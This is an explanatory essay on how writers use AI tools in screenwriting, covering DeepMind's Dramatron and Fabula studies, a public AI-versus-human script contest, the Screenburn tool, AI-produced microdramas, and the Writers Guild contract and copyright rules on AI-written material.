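Researchers can see more of what a writer and an AI each contribute by sitting with writers while they work than by looking at sales figures, which cannot show who had the idea for a book. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, produced two detailed studies of scriptwriting, in which it tested tools it had built itself.

### Dramatron and the logline

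*Co-Writing Screenplays and Theatre Scripts with Language Models* (Mirowski, Mathewson and colleagues, 2022) describes a study in which 15 theatre and film professionals wrote scripts with a system called Dramatron. Its language model could take in only about 1,500 words at a time, much less than a full script, so Dramatron built the script in stages. The writer supplied the concept as a logline, a short summary of the story. The system then produced the plan and first draft, starting with a title and characters, followed by a list of scenes, descriptions of the locations and finally the dialogue. The writer could edit any of it or ask for another version.

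Several participants found the logline hard to write. One described a "panic moment for the writer", who wants to squeeze everything important into it. Two playwrights said they would never start a piece with a story in their heads, and another participant said that playwrights often find out what a play is about after finishing it. Writers who work this way cannot give an AI the concept at the start because they don't have one yet.

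The writers changed Dramatron's list of scenes less than anything else it produced. They cut long descriptions and repetitive dialogue, and they rewrote the characters. They may have changed the list of scenes least because they liked it, or because a two-hour session gave them time to fix only the worst faults. When they had several versions of a scene summary, they tended to prefer those that shared fewer words with their own logline, though this could be chance. One participant preferred whichever suggestion was furthest from their own thinking, "because I already know what is in my head".

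Thirteen of the 15 participants answered a survey afterwards. Twelve said the system had surprised them and 11 found it helpful, but only six were proud of the result, and more than half felt that the script was not really theirs. In August 2022, improvisers performed five of the scripts at a festival in Edmonton, reading the first half of each from sealed envelopes and making up the rest. Both reviews were positive, but one credited the performers with making the flat dialogue funny, so the shows are better evidence of the improvisers' skill than of the scripts' quality.

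### Fabula and the writers who wanted more absurdity

DeepMind tried again with a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a more elaborate tool. *Fabula* (Mirowski, Wedin and colleagues, 2026) reports on hour-long interviews with 18 experts and three-hour sessions in which 25 experts used the tool. One person did both, and only a handful of the 42 participants were screenwriters. The rest included playwrights, performers, professors, television executives, a magician and a freestyle rapper.

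Fabula plans a story before writing any dialogue. For each scene it sets out what happens, what the audience learns and how they should feel. It gives each important character something to want, something to lose and an obstacle. To avoid clichés, it first lists well-known stories that the new one should not resemble. Writers can work from this plan or develop the script a few lines at a time.

The experts liked Fabula most for early ideas, for building a story's world and for breaking an idea into scenes. One playwright would use it only "at the very beginning" and never in production. Several also wanted it to comment on scripts they had already written. They were much less willing to let it write dialogue, although the same playwright kept some of its one-liners for a drag queen.

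The experiment by Li and colleagues suggested nearly the opposite for ordinary people, whose stories did well when they kept the planning and let AI write the prose. A likely reason is that professionals write better dialogue than the model and can tell the difference, while amateurs benefit from the model's smooth prose.

Writers complained that the scripts were generic and corny and that the tool was hard to control. Their attempts to get scenes in the style of Brecht and Pinter failed. Characters were white and middle class unless the writer specified otherwise, and one participant could not get the tool to make a mother evil. Adding a single character could change the whole plot. Another problem was continuity, as when one writer locked up a character in scene 3 and the character was still free in scene 6.

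One playwright said that reading Fabula's versions took longer than writing a scene from scratch, because so many of them were at an amateur's level. Economic models of easily generated ideas tend to treat this reading as a small amount of work, but for a professional who can write a good scene in an hour, it may take more effort than coming up with the idea. A television producer disliked the prospect of becoming "just a sort of arbiter of what is good or bad", which is close to the job people have in mind when they predict that taste will become the valuable skill.

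Fabula includes a program that scores scripts against 63 statements drawn mainly from books on storytelling. When it compared pairs of screenplays, its choices correlated at 0.83 with those of human annotators. But under some of the statements, a story scores higher for having no contradictions, while several experts asked for more absurdity, and two of them wanted a control to adjust it. Mirowski and colleagues admit that the program may filter out oddities that experienced writers find useful. Dramatron produced many such oddities without users asking for them, because its 2022 model was worse.

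Fabula's builders recruited the experts through their own contacts, and writers who refuse to use AI on principle are unlikely to have taken part. The group was probably more favorable to Fabula than writers in general would be, so its complaints are stronger evidence than its praise. However, those complaints concern a model that DeepMind has since replaced. By February 2026 Fabula was running on Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which may well imitate Pinter better.

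Among the 25 people in the writing sessions, novices and people from film gave Fabula the highest scores for supporting their creativity, and theatre-makers gave it the lowest. Film people had also judged Dramatron more favourably than theatre people had. The groups are very small, and Fabula kept using screenplay format when playwrights wanted a play. Still, the high scores from novices are consistent with Doshi and Hauser's finding that AI ideas help weaker writers most.

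### A contest over ten pages

The film-making website No Film School put AI-assisted writing to a public vote. In *The Results of the NFS AI vs. Human Screenwriting Challenge*, Hellerman describes writing the first ten pages of a script without AI. Matt Allen and Krista Suh used ChatGPT and Claude 3.5, a 2024 model, to brainstorm and draft theirs, then rewrote the pages. All three are professional writers.

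Both sides had to use a logline from Google's Gemini, in which a burnt-out bodyguard and a fame-obsessed pop star witness a murder and take on a crime syndicate. The pair closely resembles the couple in *The Bodyguard*, played by Kevin Costner and Whitney Houston. Because both sides were given this stale concept, the contest could test only what they did with it, not whether people have better concepts than machines.

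Hellerman assumed that the obvious choice was a romance and looked for something else. In a cigar shop he met a lawyer who felt responsible for a younger colleague, so he made the bodyguard a father figure to the singer. He wrote the pages in three hours and 24 minutes, excluding his time in the cigar shop. This is a small example of the advantage Sorkin says writers have, since no model could have overheard that conversation. But the lawyer's remark helped only because Hellerman had already rejected the romance, and a writer could reject a chatbot's first suggestion in the same way.

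Readers voted Hellerman's pages the better screenplay, but they also thought his were the ones written with AI. If the same people voted in both polls, some of them must have preferred the script they thought was written with AI. Readers split about evenly on which script they would keep reading, the question closest to a producer's decision.

Each poll drew about 500 votes. A random sample of that size would be accurate to within about four percentage points, but these voters were people who happened to see the posts on social media, and Hellerman had to remove a number of bots. He also competed in the contest he reported on, and he is open about thinking that AI makes writers lazy. The fairest conclusion is that professionals using AI produced ten pages that this audience found about as readable as those of a professional working alone. It is impossible to say how much of the credit belongs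 to the models, because Allen and Suh rewrote the output.

Allen argued for AI because it is fast, and he expects most producers to choose it for a first draft. Hellerman replies that a writer on assignment usually has three months, needs little more than one month to write a first draft, and gains nothing by showing pages early. If Hellerman is right, AI saves film writers time at a stage when they already have enough, though other parts of the business are more pressed for time.

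### Screenburn and the microdrama

A screenwriting tool called Screenburn opened to the public in December 2026. *AI-AI-GO!* (Myers, 2026) quotes a report in the trade paper Deadline that more than 600 writers and five microdrama studios had used a test version. Writers answer questions about character, story and format, and the tool lays out a story arc from their answers. It also scores a script on where it is likely to keep or lose viewers. Writers can switch the AI off at any stage. C21Media's *Writing ‘due an AI update’ say co-creators of AI screenwriting tool Screenburn* (2026) reports a promise of scripts within hours.

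Myers, a screenwriter for 40 years, thinks Screenburn confuses formulas with stories. He considers it the latest in a line of products like Dramatica, a program he received for free in the 1990s, which described a character's psychology based on the answers to about 50 yes-or-no questions. He makes a better argument when he quotes the screenwriter Tony Gilroy, who says he writes 50 pages of rubbish before he finds out what he is doing. A writer like Gilroy would have to fill in a questionnaire before he had any answers, much as playwrights had to give Dramatron a logline.

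That is a good reason for Gilroy not to use Screenburn, but it doesn't show that the tool gives bad results to people who would never write the 50 pages. Myers judges the tool from Deadline's description, and the founders offer little other evidence. He notes that the two branches of the writers' union have 21,000 members, so Screenburn's 600 users would be under 3% of the membership even if they all belonged. The figure also doesn't measure how many of those users finished a script.

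The founders also mention a well-known showrunner and a British production company that use Screenburn but do not want to be named. The claim is plausible, but nobody can check it. Myers thinks such users are embarrassed, and if he is right, other writers will be hiding their use of AI too. A detector would also miss anyone who took only the premise from a chatbot. The lack of visible AI in Hollywood scripts is therefore weak evidence that screenwriters don't use it.

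Myers is not surprised that microdrama studios were among the first customers. Microdramas are serials for phones, usually with episodes of one to three minutes. In *Hollywood gets into the microdrama race as mobile-first storytelling draws stars*, Landrum (2026) says the stories center on romance, betrayal and redemption, and cites *The Double Life of My Billionaire Husband* as a typical title. Companies tend to give away the first episodes and charge for the rest. The research firm Omdia expects the format to earn $14 billion worldwide in 2026.

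China released 128,000 short dramas in the first three months of 2026, about 1,400 a day, and AI generated an estimated 95% of them, according to gen-ai.news' *ByteDance launches Dramagic, a full-pipeline AI platform for producing short dramas* (2026). The site gives no method for the estimate, and "AI-generated" may refer only to the pictures. But AI tools now handle writing too. Dramagic, from TikTok's parent company ByteDance, takes a project from script to video preview. TechNode's *ByteDance launches AI studio for short-drama production* (2026) reports that a month later the company's Jimeng AI opened a studio that also covers script development. Patton (2026), in *AI-Generated Microdramas Are Real — and Thriving Under Our Noses*, calls the method "human-assisted AI production".

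AI reached this format early partly because of the formula, since a model that tends towards familiar plots is at little disadvantage where viewers want them. Another reason is probably that the format needs little judgement in advance. A company that can make a serial cheaply can release it, see at which episode people stop paying, and make more of whatever worked. Viewers then select what succeeds, as readers do on Amazon. By contrast, a studio with $100 million to spend on one film has to choose before anyone has seen it.

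Low costs can also encourage originality. The actor and producer Issa Rae told Landrum that microdramas leave room for risks because they cost less than television or film. Her company's thriller *Screen Time* drew nearly 75 million views in its first week. Views don't measure revenue, and Rae's fame must have helped, but her case is a reason not to assume that cheap production always leads to another story about a billionaire husband.

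### What the Writers Guild agreement covers

American film and television writers have a contract that limits what studios can do with AI, however good it becomes. Their union, the Writers Guild of America (WGA), went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Writers feared studios would use it to generate first drafts and hire people only to revise them, for much less money, according to *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections* (2023). Mike Schur, who created *The Good Place*, thought the studios might decide before 2026 that they didn't need writers at all.

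The contract that followed, WGA (2023), stops companies from saving money by having AI write the first draft. Under the contract, AI is not a writer and nothing it writes counts as literary material, the term for what writers are paid to produce. A company that gives a writer an AI screenplay to rewrite must disclose that AI wrote it and pay at least the minimum for a full screenplay, plus the supplement due to a writer who starts without existing material. The AI draft does not reduce the writer's credit or take away "separated rights", which the author of original material keeps and which include payment for sequels.

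The contract gives worked examples for the first two cases below. The others follow from its wording.

| Use of AI | What the agreement requires |
|---|---|
| A company gives a writer an AI screenplay to rewrite | Disclosure, and pay as for an original screenplay |
| A company gives a writer an AI story to turn into a television script | Disclosure, and pay for both story and script |
| A company tells a writer to write with ChatGPT | Not allowed as a condition of employment |
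| A writer on a job asks a chatbot for ideas | The company's consent |
| An executive gets a premise from a chatbot and tells it to a writer | Nothing that clearly applies |
| A company uses AI to rank the scripts it receives | No limit, but the guild can ask to discuss it |

The rules on what companies give writers apply to "written material", so they protect scriptwriting much better than coming up with ideas. An executive who tells a writer a chatbot's premise in conversation has supplied nothing written. A one-sentence premise in an email is harder to classify, because it is written but much shorter than the story and screenplay in the examples. The rule for writers is stricter, because they need the company's consent to use generative AI at all. On a plain reading, that includes asking it for ideas, though a company would seldom find out. If writers have consent, the script still counts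 as their own work for pay and credit.

The article on AI protects selection even less than it protects ideas. It doesn't stop a studio from replacing its script readers with a program or using the program to decide which writers get a meeting. The guild bargains for writers, who have an interest in how scripts are selected, but reading scripts was never their job.

The current contract, WGA (2026), runs until 1 May 2030 and leaves nearly all of this unchanged. Its one addition on AI requires a company to notify the guild when it is paid to license scripts for training a commercial AI system. The guild can then ask to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* found the guild's summary fairly light on AI. Members still approved the deal by 4,282 votes to 456, the WGA (2026) announced in April.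 It is hard to tell from the vote whether they were satisfied with the AI rules, because the union's struggling health fund was a main issue in the negotiations. Four years is a long time to keep rules from 2023 when the models are improving so fast.

The guild does worry about spoken ideas when a company wants AI to transcribe a writer's pitch. WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page of advice updated in November, tells writers to refuse. The guild regards a transcript as free written work that the writer leaves behind. The transcript would also put the idea into a form that the company could paste into a chatbot.

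### Copyright and the unsold pitch

Copyright gives studios another reason to want a human author. Under US law only a human can be an author, so a script that a model wrote by itself has no copyright and a rival could film it. If a person rewrites it, the law protects what that person added. The guild's contract allows companies to reject any use of AI that could weaken their copyright, and a studio planning sequels and merchandise has good reason to do so.

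US copyright protects the expression of an idea, not the idea itself, so a studio loses no protection by taking a premise from a chatbot instead of a screenwriter. Once a person has written the script, the studio can own it in the usual way. Both the contract and the law therefore discourage studios from using AI to write scripts, but do little to stop them from using it to find ideas.

A writer whom a studio hires to turn a chatbot's premise into a story and a script may lose nothing, since they still do both jobs and get paid for both. The writers who lose are those who hoped to sell the studio an idea of their own. Luo found that writers without a recent major credit often sell pitches, but no rule obliges a studio to hear one when it already has a hundred premises from a chatbot.
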